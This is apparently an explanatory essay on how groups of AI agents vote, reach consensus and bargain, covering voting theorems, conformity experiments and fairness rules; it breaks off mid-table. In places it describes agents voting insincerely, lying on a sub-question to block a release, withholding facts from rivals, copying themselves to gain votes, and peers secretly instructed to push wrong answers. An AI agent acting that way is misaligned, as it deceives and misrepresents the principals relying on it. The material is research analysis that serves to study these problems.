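| Method | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority votes on each pair of options | A real ranking |
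| Plurality (most first choices wins) | Independence |
| Borda count | Independence |
| One agent decides | No dictator |
| Majority votes, used only when preferences are single-peaked | Any preferences |

The Borda count gives points for each place in a ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The three release plans tie at 3 points each. Now suppose agent 1 swaps its bottom two plans, putting "tested" above "limited". "Tested" rises to 4 points and beats "now", which still has 3. No agent has changed how it ranks "tested" against "now", so the Borda count violates independence.

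Independence is probably the easiest of the five conditions to give up. According to the encyclopedia, it would forbid a group to use voters' opinions of Ralph Nader when ranking Al Gore against George W. Bush in the 2000 US election, even though Nader was on the ballot. Opinions about a third option can be relevant, since a voter who ranks several options between two others may strongly prefer one of those two to the other. But a rule that uses these opinions also gives voters a reason to misreport them.

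### Ballots that say more than a ranking

Arrow's theorem applies to voting rules that use rankings, so some rules avoid it by using other input. In approval voting, each voter marks every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. If each release agent approves its top two plans, every plan gets two approvals. If agent 1 instead approves only "now" and agent 3 only "tested", while agent 2 still approves its top two, "tested" wins with two approvals and the other plans get one each. The result depends on how many plans each agent approves, which its ranking doesn't determine.

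In score voting, each agent gives every plan a number, and the plan with the highest average wins. A ballot can show how strongly an agent prefers one plan to another. But averaging the numbers assumes that a point means the same thing from every agent.

The release agents' utilities show how much this matters. The rows below give totals for the same preferences on different scales. In the second row, each agent gives 10 to its favourite plan and 0 to no decision. In the third, it gives the 0 to its least favourite plan instead.

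| Scale | now | limited | tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities as first stated | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| From no decision to favourite | 21.1 | 19.6 | 20.3 |
| From least favourite to favourite | 15 | 15 | 16 |

"Now" wins on one scale and "tested" wins on the other, even though the agents' preferences are the same. Both scales are meant to give the agents an equal say. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) object that such methods may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. The same methods could give a company that hardly cares about the release as much say as one that depends on it.

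Voters can also grade the options in words, such as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", instead of numbers. Comparing the median grades satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, but this works only if the voters share a standard. When one agent's "acceptable" may be another's "good", the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

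### When an agent gains by voting insincerely

Suppose each release agent votes for one plan, and the most cautious plan wins any tie. If they all vote sincerely, each plan gets one vote and the tie-break picks "tested", agent 1's last choice. If agent 1 votes for "limited" instead, "limited" wins by two votes to one, and agent 1 gets a plan worth 5 to it instead of 2. Agent 3, whose first choice was "tested", now gets the plan it likes least.

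In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no reasonable voting rule fully prevents voters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and no single voter always decides the winner, then under some set of preferences a voter can gain by misreporting its own. The theorem does not show how often such opportunities arise or whether voters will notice them.

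Score voting is open to the same tactic. On the scale from no decision to favourite, agent 3 gives "now" 6.7 points. If it lowered that score to 0, the total for "now" would fall to 14.4 and "tested" would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports an argument that median grades are harder to manipulate, because exaggerating a grade often leaves the median unchanged. It also gives an example in which a voter manipulates them successfully.

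Borda is said to have replied indignantly to this objection that his scheme was intended for honest people. Designers of software agents could instead draw one agent at random and adopt its first choice. No agent would then have a reason to lie, because its ballot would count only if it were drawn. If each agent were equally likely to be drawn, the expected utilities would be 5 for agent 1, about 6.7 for agent 2 and 6 for agent 3, all better than no decision. But the draw could impose a plan that everyone except one agent dislikes. If preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median voter's favourite also removes the incentive to lie.

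There is still little evidence about how often language models vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 600 elections with five voters each. Each prompt gives the model its own preferences, the other four ballots and the voting rule. A program then tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120 rankings, to look for a better result. A better result was available in half the elections. Some prompts ask for a sincere vote, some ask for the best possible result, and some remind the model that honest voting matters.

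The paper includes no results for language models, and its authors found no peer-reviewed study measuring how well models do this task. A program that votes at random would improve its result in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible, so a model has to beat that figure to show any skill. Agents that can write code are unlikely to be held back by a lack of skill, since they could run the same exhaustive search themselves. It is less clear whether they would choose to, particularly when nobody has told them either to vote honestly or to win. In a real vote, they also may not know the other ballots.

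Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also describe earlier work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit, and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers its ballots to the voters' next choices. To exploit it, a voter has to predict the order of elimination.

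### Voting on the reasons

Agents often divide a decision into smaller questions and vote on each. This can produce a result that most of them reject. Suppose the release agents agree to release now if, and only if, the old accounts are safe and a month's delay would be worse than a rushed launch. They then judge as follows:

| | The old accounts are safe | Delay is worse than a rushed launch | Release now |
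|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the majority accepts both reasons for releasing now and rejects the release that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general version of it in 2002. No procedure can accept any consistent set of individual judgements as input, treat all members alike, apply the same rule to every question, and always produce complete and consistent group judgements.

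The group has to choose which votes to act on. If the agents vote only on the two reasons, they release now and can give a coherent explanation. If they vote only on the plan, they wait but have no shared explanation, because agent 2 objects over safety and agent 3 over cost.

Voting on the reasons also creates a motive to lie. Agent 3 believes the accounts are safe but opposes the release. It could block the release by voting "no" on safety, which would flip the majority on that question. The group would then record a false finding about the accounts, which could mislead it in later decisions. Testing the accounts would prevent this, but no test can check agent 3's answer on whether delay is worse.

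### Voters that can be copied

Giving each agent one vote rests on the assumption that a voter can't easily become two voters, which is usually true of people. But Company 1 could start two more copies of its agent, giving "Now" three votes out of five. The other companies could do the same, and the result would depend on who could afford to run the most copies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software is quick and easy to copy exactly, as long as the hardware is available.

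On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, one person could easily create many accounts. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people controlling the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz's Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. Nobody was using these accounts to vote, but a poll that counted each account once would have given Nagli a third of the votes.

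A voting rule can't solve this on its own. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) calls a rule strongly false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting several votes, whether identical or different. If voters may have any preferences, the only such rules always choose the same option, regardless of the ballots. Under narrower assumptions about preferences, some useful rules resist duplicate votes. For example, a group choosing items from a list can approve each item with a single vote or require a unanimous one. Extra ballots don't help, because one is already enough to approve an item under the first rule or block it under the second. The three companies could likewise require unanimous consent to a plan, but then any one could hold out until the release window closed.

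Giving each principal one vote, however many agents it runs, removes the reward for copying. But someone has to find out who is behind each agent, and a principal can set up subsidiaries or false accounts. The rule also gives a company with a hundred customers the same say as one with a million. A related idea is to divide an agent's vote among its copies. This keeps the total fixed, but if a copy goes to work for a different principal, that principal would have only a fraction of a vote.

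Votes could also be weighted by each company's stake in the decision, such as its number of affected users. This accounts for unequal effects, but it gives every company a reason to exaggerate its stake, and a company with more than half the weight would always win. Weighting also may not produce a winner. If the three companies have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, any two can still outvote the third, so the majority cycle remains.

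In quadratic voting, voters show how much they care by buying votes. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and five cost $25, and the voters share the money afterwards. A small group with strong preferences can therefore outvote a large group with weak ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections that arise from unequal wealth: it is unclear whether the method produces better results overall than majority rule, and people may not accept a decision as legitimate if voters bought their influence. Agents that can copy themselves add another problem, because five copies that each buy one vote pay $5 in total, while a single agent would pay $25 for the same five votes.

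Treating principals equally also does not determine whose values the votes reflect. If all three companies use copies of the same model, the model's tendencies may influence all three votes, even though each company has only one. Each company would need to give its agent clear instructions and have some way to check that the agent followed them.

### How groups of agents have voted

Designers of multi-agent systems have mostly used simple methods. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems built on language models. Most let one agent decide, often with advice from the others, or used plurality voting. Only one used externally assigned utilities. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, reviewed papers up to February 2025 and found that most systems relied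 on majority voting, a judge or consensus.

Zhao and colleagues also built GEDI, a tool that lets agents use other voting rules, and tested it with groups of ten copies of the same model. On exam questions in many subjects, following one randomly chosen GPT-4 agent gave 75.6% accuracy. Plurality voting raised this to 82.5%, and five ranking-based rules, including the Borda count, each reached 81.9%. Voting at all mattered much more than which of these rules the agents used. Score voting worked badly for some small models. On science questions, a small Llama 3 model reached 44.4% accuracy with it and 71.3% with plurality.

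These tests provide little evidence about conflicts of values. Every question had a correct answer, and the agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, so they had no competing interests to represent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and suggest a test of how well a group's choice represents its members' preferences.

The AI Village comes closer to an ordinary election. In this project, run by AI Digest, agents built on models from several companies share a chat and pursue a common goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* describes how the agents chose a leader. The account is AI-written and carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. GPT-5 prepared an online ballot but never published it, so the agents held an approval vote in the chat after the deadline had passed. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro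 tied with nine approvals each, and DeepSeek won the runoff with seven of the eight votes.

Approval voting is prone to ties like this one, and it also often failed to produce a decision in Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments. The runoff broke the tie by making each agent name one candidate. A runoff would not have helped the release agents, because each plan would have received one vote.

The village election was also an easy case, because the winner only got to choose the group's next project and no principal stood to lose much. DeepSeek chose an interactive fiction game. Four days after the first election, DeepSeek won another by nine votes to none, with its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also voting for it. But the agents voted in a shared chat, where later voters could see earlier votes, so some may have been following the others.

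## Does discussion among AI agents produce real agreement?

Agents that talk until they all agree may also be following one another. Suppose the three release agents discuss their plans and all end up supporting "now". Agent 2 may have seen test results that put the risk of failure below 5%, the point at which "now" becomes its best option. Or it may have given in because the other two agents supported "now". Or all three agents may run on a model whose training favours quick releases, so they would have ended up supporting "now" whatever their companies wanted.

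Company 2 has good reason to accept the result only in the first case. Social pressure and shared training can both produce artificial consensus, in which agents settle on one option even though their assigned values should lead them to different ones. The final vote is three to none in every case, so Company 2 can't tell from the vote which case occurred.

### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia isolated social pressure from argument in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026). They gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

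An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives the rule that nearly all the models followed. The probability that an agent picks the first option is

P = ½ × (tanh(β × m) + 1)

Here m is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model tends to follow the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents choose the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent picks at random. If β is 1, it picks the first option about 60% of the time, the share that option already has, so the lead doesn't grow. If β is 3, it picks the first option 77% of the time, and the lead grows until almost all the agents choose it.

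In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed completely in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Most models followed the majority less strongly as groups grew. Llama 3 70B agents could reliably agree in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo agents up to about 1,000. These models are old, but the more capable ones followed the majority more strongly, so newer models may well follow it strongly too.

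Following the majority is harmless when the options are meaningless, as they were in the experiment. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment also had no correct answers, unequal information or practical consequences. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible for agents with a shared goal, but agents with competing goals have something to lose by conforming.

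A follow-up experiment, reported in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), used options that models do have preferences about. It tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. When 50 Gemma 3 27B agents started out evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards self-identification. When 90% of them started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed there. The agents had heard no arguments, so only the starting majority can explain the difference. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model chose renewable energy whatever the starting split, because its preference was strong enough to overcome the majority.

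The researchers also added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides on the gender question and did not switch back when the researchers removed those agents. Thirty-five is not a small number beside 50, though the paper warns that small numbers of hostile agents can do this. The paper also counts a group as misaligned when the group settles on the opposite of its usual choice, even if that opposite is harmless.

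Models can agree with a group's wrong answer even when they can find the right one alone. Dolan describes another study by members of the same team, in which models compared the lengths of lines. They were always right when asked alone, but often gave the wrong answer after reading that a group of other participants had chosen it. They conformed more when the others were described as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

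In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read the opinions of five others before answering a factual question. Some of the five had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Longer arguments and more capable opponents swayed the agent more.

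Deferring to three peers out of five can be reasonable on a question of fact, since a majority of honest, competent and independent peers is good evidence. But if two other agents want to release now, agent 2 learns only what companies 1 and 3 want.

### Failing to agree with nothing at stake

Agents that tend to follow the majority may still fail to reach a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50. The agents had to settle on one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds, and had no reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a justification and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop.

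Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, even though none included a saboteur. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failures were timeouts. Mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

These are small models from a single family, and stronger ones might do better. The task was also harder than choosing between two options, because there was usually no majority to follow at the start. But every agent could see all the proposals, so if they had all agreed beforehand to adopt the lowest starting number, they would have finished in the second round. A group whose members share a common interest may therefore fail to agree because it lacks a procedure for choosing.

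### One model in seven roles

Copies of a model can agree before they communicate. When Anthropic started 30 agents simultaneously on its game-building task, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Sharing a name is harmless, but if copies also share a preference, it can override the values that a designer assigned. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that models have opinions of their own, and questions the assumption that a prompt controls an agent's behaviour so fully that models are interchangeable.

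Such agreement can even be correct. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that agents simulating people drifted towards the scientifically accurate view, so they poorly represented people who reject the scientific consensus on climate change. When the researchers told the agents to favour evidence for their existing views, the groups split.

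Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, tested how much agreement disappears when agents with different values also run on different models. In each of 120 deliberations, three agents debated three policies, each defending one. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the policies without seeing one another's rankings. Three were told to judge by security, and the others by risk tolerance, pragmatism, simplicity or performance. Half the deliberations were about balancing keeping families together against protecting children, and half were about a shortage of affordable housing.

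In 50 deliberations, every agent ran on Mistral-7B. In the other 70, the seven evaluators ran on seven different small models. Sela measured agreement by first-choice concentration:

concentration = (v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

Here v is the number of evaluators who put the most popular policy first, and 7/3 is the number that each policy would get in a perfectly even split. The measure is 100% when all seven agree, 57.1% when five do, and 14.3% when the vote splits 3–2–2. The table gives the averages, with the matching average number of votes for the most popular policy:

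| | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% (5.6 votes) | 46.1% (4.5 votes) |
| Housing | 46.0% (4.5 votes) | 22.9% (3.4 votes) |

On housing, the choice of model also changed the winner. With Mistral-7B alone, public housing came first in 23 of 25 deliberations. With seven models, rent control came first in 15 of 35, public housing in 12 and deregulation in three, with five ties. A designer who had used only Mistral-7B would have reported a nearly consistent preference for public housing, though much of that preference came from the model.

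The evaluators never saw one another's votes, so pressure from other evaluators can't explain their agreement. Shared training probably explains much of it. However, the debaters also ran on different models in the mixed groups, so the evaluators read different arguments. Sela ran no deliberations without a debate, so it is hard to separate the effect of shared training from the effect of the arguments.

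Some of the remaining agreement may be genuine. On child welfare, a programme of intensive family support won all 25 deliberations that used one model and 32 of the 35 that used seven. It offered smaller caseloads and more frequent visits, which evaluators with different values could all favour.

### Faithful reasoning and diverse votes

An evaluator can dissent for reasons unrelated to its assigned value, so more disagreement isn't always better. One of Sela's security evaluators, for example, often argued from performance instead. Sela therefore had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score each evaluator's reasoning from 0 to 1 for how faithfully it reflected the assigned value. Sela did not give Claude the rankings. Sela then multiplied each evaluator's Borda points by its score to give less faithful evaluators less weight.

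On child welfare, this weighting lowered concentration further, from 46.1% to 40.8%, because several of the less faithful evaluators usually sided with the majority. On housing, it raised concentration from 22.9% to 26.6%. The evaluators for performance and risk tolerance had the highest scores, 0.95 and 0.86, and both usually preferred deregulation. The weighting changed the Borda count winner in 19 of the 35 housing deliberations.

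Sela calls this a trade-off between fidelity and diversity, and recommends reporting the results both with and without the weights. Weighting by the quality of reasoning has a further problem when agents represent real principals. If company 3 uses a cheaper model that explains the company's position badly, the weighting would reduce company 3's influence, although its help-desk costs are just as real. The group would do better to ask company 3 to confirm its position or replace its agent.

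Sela first tried to improve the evaluators' reasoning by having them reconsider, and three designs failed. In the first, evaluators read summaries of everyone's criticisms. They tended to switch to whichever policy nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had originally supported. In the second, each evaluator read only criticism from a perspective that conflicted with its own, but a single counter-argument could still make it abandon its position. In the third, evaluators reread their own reasoning and checked it against their assigned value, but no evaluator changed its vote in ten test runs.

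Sela concludes that models of this size either hold their position or give it up entirely. An agent that represents someone in a discussion needs to be able to consider an objection and reject it, but these models don't do this. Sela also examined pairs of values that should conflict, such as security and risk tolerance. Both sides reasoned faithfully in only 55.2% of these pairs on child welfare and 44.8% on housing. The evidence comes from two policy questions and one set of small models, so it doesn't show how well the frontier models of late 2026 would keep to an assigned value.

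### Better at mathematics, further to the right

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) compared how discussion affects agents' answers to factual and political questions, using over 10,000 simulated communities. Most communities had 32 agents running on the same model. The agents either answered mathematics problems with two possible answers or said whether they agreed with political statements. For the political statements, each agent spoke for a person with a described background, personality and politics.

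In each of the discussion's eight rounds, every agent read short messages from the agents it was linked to, sorted by whether it supposedly tended to agree or disagree with the sender. The researchers sampled every agent's opinion five times before the first message and again after each round.

On the mathematics problems, communities with each of the four main models switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. This counts against the proof by Choi and colleagues that debate does not improve expected accuracy. Their proof assumed that agents only count one another's answers. But the agents had to answer without working through the problem, and their messages had to include a reason. Some of the gain may therefore have come from reasoning that an agent could have done alone. The researchers also selected questions on which the agents' answers varied, so the gain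 may be smaller on ordinary questions.

El and colleagues fitted an equation to estimate how strongly each message pulled its reader towards the sender's answer. Among senders that an agent supposedly tended to agree with, those with the right answer pulled 11% to 17% harder than those with the wrong one, depending on the model. Most of the pull therefore did not depend on whether the answer was right. In most combinations of model and question type, agents moved slightly even towards senders they supposedly tended to disagree with.

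On the political statements, the balance of opinion shifted to the right with three of the four models. The share of communities that leaned right changed as follows:

| Model | Before discussion | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | slightly below 53% |

For half of the 12 statements in this analysis, agreeing was the left-leaning answer, so a habit of saying "agree" can't explain the drift. GPT-4o mini communities began mostly on the left and still moved right, so following the initial majority doesn't fully explain it either.

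A real person might also change their mind after hearing others' reasons, so no single switch was necessarily a mistake. But the groups moved mostly in one direction, while the people the agents represented stayed the same. If those people had sent the agents to vote for them, the length of the discussion could have changed the result.

The same kind of equation also predicted opinions well in a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mixing recent models therefore doesn't eliminate peer influence, though this test didn't measure whether the group drifted to the right.

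### Facts that agents fail to share

A group can also settle on the wrong option because its members never pool what they know. Suppose four agents are choosing between suppliers A and B. All four know the same three facts in favour of A, and each knows one fact in favour of B that the others don't. If all the facts matter equally, each agent will prefer A, but together they have three reasons for A and four for B, so they should choose B. If they start by comparing their preferences, they will find that they all prefer A and may stop before sharing the facts that favour B.

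Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when the facts needed to solve it are split among the members of a group. Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind about hiring, investments and buying property. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Each model took part in 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%. Tossing one coin for the whole group would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the difficulty was in bringing the facts together rather than judging them.

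Human groups fail in the same way when a member never mentions a fact that only they know, or doesn't press it once a consensus has formed. More capable models did better in Anthropic's test, but even Mythos 5 did much worse in a group than alone.

Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter would not fully solve the problem, because an agent that readily believes facts only one other agent reports is easier to deceive. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The risk is greater when other agents have something to gain from deception. In the hidden-profile test, the group had a single best answer to find, but a company's agent might withhold a fact that helps a rival plan.

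### What a vote would miss

Discussion is still worth having, because without it those four agents would vote unanimously for the wrong supplier. Mythos 5's results show that agents can often bring out the missing facts. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, cite earlier findings that debate between two agents substantially improved factual accuracy and that groups of three models made more utilitarian moral judgements than single models. The second effect is harder to call an improvement, because a principal may not want its agent to become more utilitarian.

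Discussion can also narrow a dispute over values without changing anyone's values. Agent 3 ranks "limited" last because of the extra support work it involves, and the majority cycle could end if companies 1 and 2 took over that work. The other agents can't make that offer until agent 3 explains its objection, because a ballot shows only how it ranks the plans. Company 3 would still want low costs and a well-tested release, but "limited" would now suit it better.

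These benefits depend on agents exchanging facts and reasons before they announce which plan they support. Each agent could first submit what it knows and what its principal would lose under each plan. The group could then look for missing facts and possible changes to the plans before voting. Agents would then see less of a majority to follow while they are still learning about the options, though this order does not make them honest.

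### How to tell real agreement from artificial consensus

An easy first check is for each agent to privately record its ranking and its estimate of the failure rate before and after the discussion. The group can then see which agents changed their rankings, and whether they did so because their estimates changed. If agent 2 accepts "now" in the chat but still ranks it last in private, it has agreed to the plan without coming to prefer it. That can be a reasonable compromise, but the group should not record it as a change of mind.

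Rerunning the discussion with different models and the same instructions, as Sela did, can help reveal a bias that all the agents had from the start, which private votes can't do. If the agreement disappears, the first result depended at least partly on the model. If it remains, there is more reason to trust it, though models from different companies can share a bias.

The group can test for social pressure by keeping the arguments the same and changing the apparent majority. For example, fresh copies of agent 2 could read the same messages with different numbers of supporters listed for each plan. If the copies choose whichever plan is shown with more supporters, the arguments probably did not persuade them. Repeating the discussion also helps, because El and colleagues found that the same group often developed differently when it discussed the same question again.

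An agent asked why it changed its mind may invent a plausible reason after the fact, so it's more reliable to check whether the new information would justify the change by the agent's own values. If the discussion raises agent 1's estimate of the failure rate from 10% to 30%, agent 1 has good reason to switch from "now" to "limited". But if it switches to "tested", which it ranks below "limited" at any failure rate, the new estimate can't be the reason.

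Agent 1 might have learned something else, such as that its customers would not mind waiting. It might have given in to the others. Or it might have accepted "tested" because company 3 offered to do most of the testing. In that case, the agents have struck a bargain but still disagree about which plan is best.

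## How can agents divide the gains when they disagree about fairness?

Suppose company 3 wins agent 1 over to "tested" by offering to do more than its share of the twelve days of testing. Company 1 will agree if company 3 does at least six days, and company 3 is willing to do up to ten. Both would accept any number from six to ten, but company 1 wants ten and company 3 wants six. Economists call this a bargaining problem. All the parties prefer any of several possible agreements to the default outcome, but they rank those agreements differently.

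### Four rules for choosing an agreement

Stastny and colleagues use a small game in which the usual principles of fairness conflict. Two agents each choose A or B at the same time. If both choose A, agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing, which is the default outcome. The agents can also toss a fair coin that both can see to decide whether both choose A or both choose B, which gives agent 1 an average of 3 and agent 2 an average of 1.5.

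Four rules are common:

- **Utilitarian:** choose the largest sum. A gives 5 and B gives 4, so this rule picks A.
- **Egalitarian:** make the smallest gain over the default as large as possible. That gain is 1 with A and 2 with B, so this rule picks B.
- **Nash:** choose the largest product of the gains. A and B both give 4, but the coin gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so this rule picks the coin.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** give each agent the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. The coin gives agent 1 three of a possible 4 and agent 2 one and a half of a possible 2. Both get three quarters, so this rule also picks the coin.

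All of these except the utilitarian rule measure gains from the default, so a different default can change the result even if the agreements stay the same. Suppose agent 1 could earn 1 on its own if the two failed to match. If the agents use a weighted coin that lands on A with probability q, agent 1 gets 2 + 2q on average and agent 2 gets 2 − q. The Nash product is then (1 + 2q)(2 − q), which is largest when q is 75%. The other rules give different answers:

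| Rule | Chance of A if both get 0 without a deal | Chance of A if agent 1 gets 1 without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 100% |
| Egalitarian | 0% | 33% |
| Nash | 50% | 75% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 57% |

The rules also differ in whether they need the agents' utilities to be on a common scale. If agent 2 tripled all its numbers, its preferences would stay the same, but the sums would become 7 for A and 8 for B, and the utilitarian rule would switch to B. The Nash rule would not switch, because every product would triple. The Nash rule can therefore compare the three release plans even though the agents' utilities are on separate scales. The products are 8 × 4 × 6 = 192 for "now", 135 for "limited" and 126 for "tested", so if the companies had to pick one plan outright, the Nash rule would pick "now".

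Agent 2 ranks "now" last and might ask why the product of the parties' gains should decide. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that only this rule meets four conditions: it wastes no possible gain, treats the parties alike, makes the same choice if a party's utilities are rescaled, and keeps that choice if an option it didn't choose is removed. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with a requirement that better opportunities leave no one worse off, which led to a different rule. Both the original condition and its replacement are reasonable, so the companies can't use the proofs alone to decide which rule to adopt.

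### Cooperative agents that end with nothing

Suppose two companies train their agents separately for the game above. One trains its agent to maximise the sum, so the agent learns to play A. The other trains its agent to help whoever is worse off, so the agent learns to play B. Both agents are trying to be fair, but their choices never match, so they get nothing in every round.

Stastny and colleagues produced such failures in 2021 with small learning systems. In one game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Each agent could take certain coins alone, but the two had to step on other coins together to collect them, and these shared coins benefited one agent more than the other. Always taking the shared coins gave the largest combined payoff, while a rule that penalised inequality let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take its own coins. An agent trained to maximise the combined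 payoff could mistake this for cheating and punish it.

The researchers' remedy was a norm-adaptive policy, which lets an agent follow different principles in different circumstances. It works as follows:

1. The designer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions, and the agent starts with one of them.
2. The agent watches how its partner plays.
3. If the partner is following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its own set.
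4. If the partner is cheating, the agent punishes it.

The agent checks for a difference in principles before it punishes anyone. In the coin game, pairs of agents scored as follows, where 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two welfare functions and 0 is a failure to cooperate:

| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | 0.82 |
| Less inequality | Less inequality | 0.95 |
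| Sum | Less inequality | 0.12 |
| Sum | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Less inequality | 0.91 |
| Either | Either | 0.91 |

One flexible agent was enough to recover most of the gains. However, having different principles did not always reduce the gains. When the first agent wanted less inequality and the second wanted the largest sum, the pair scored 0.92 even though neither agent was flexible.

An agent that accepts either principle of fairness will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Each company therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn, but if both do, they risk getting nothing.

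Stastny and colleagues show that no design fully avoids this problem. In the game with A and B, suppose agent 1 holds out for A and agent 2 for B, each with a strategy that its partner can't exploit. Agent 1 can then get no more than the 2 it would get from B, because otherwise agent 2's strategy would be exploitable. By the same reasoning, agent 2 can get no more than the 1 it would get from A. At best they end up with 2 and 1, while either agreement would give both agents at least that much and one of them more.

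### How language models bargain

Those agents could not talk, and each knew the other's payoffs exactly. Language models can argue for a particular split, and recent experiments suggest that they seldom fail to agree. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks and found that they agreed easily but struggled to reach deals that were both efficient and evenly split.

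Language models may be too agreeable when they bargain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs that calculate the most profitable move. The programs often rejected offers and people made concessions out of fairness, while the language models accepted most offers. Total gains could be similar despite these differences. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) attributes models' weaknesses to pretraining, which rewards fluency and agreeableness instead of strategy. An agent that accepts most offers rarely ends up with nothing, but its principal gets whatever the other side offers.

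Models may also tend towards a particular split. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that the split depended on which company made the model, even when agents exchanged only numbers. Forbidding messages shifted deals in favour of buyers for OpenAI's baseline and mid-tier models, and in favour of sellers for Gemini's mid-tier and flagship models. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites evidence that fairness in such bargaining comes from pretraining and is not explicitly guaranteed. Two companies could therefore end up with conflicting principles without having chosen any.

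Some failures have nothing to do with principles. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one model represent three groups. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. A single "no" left every group with its fallback. In one game, the payoffs were:

| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
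| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
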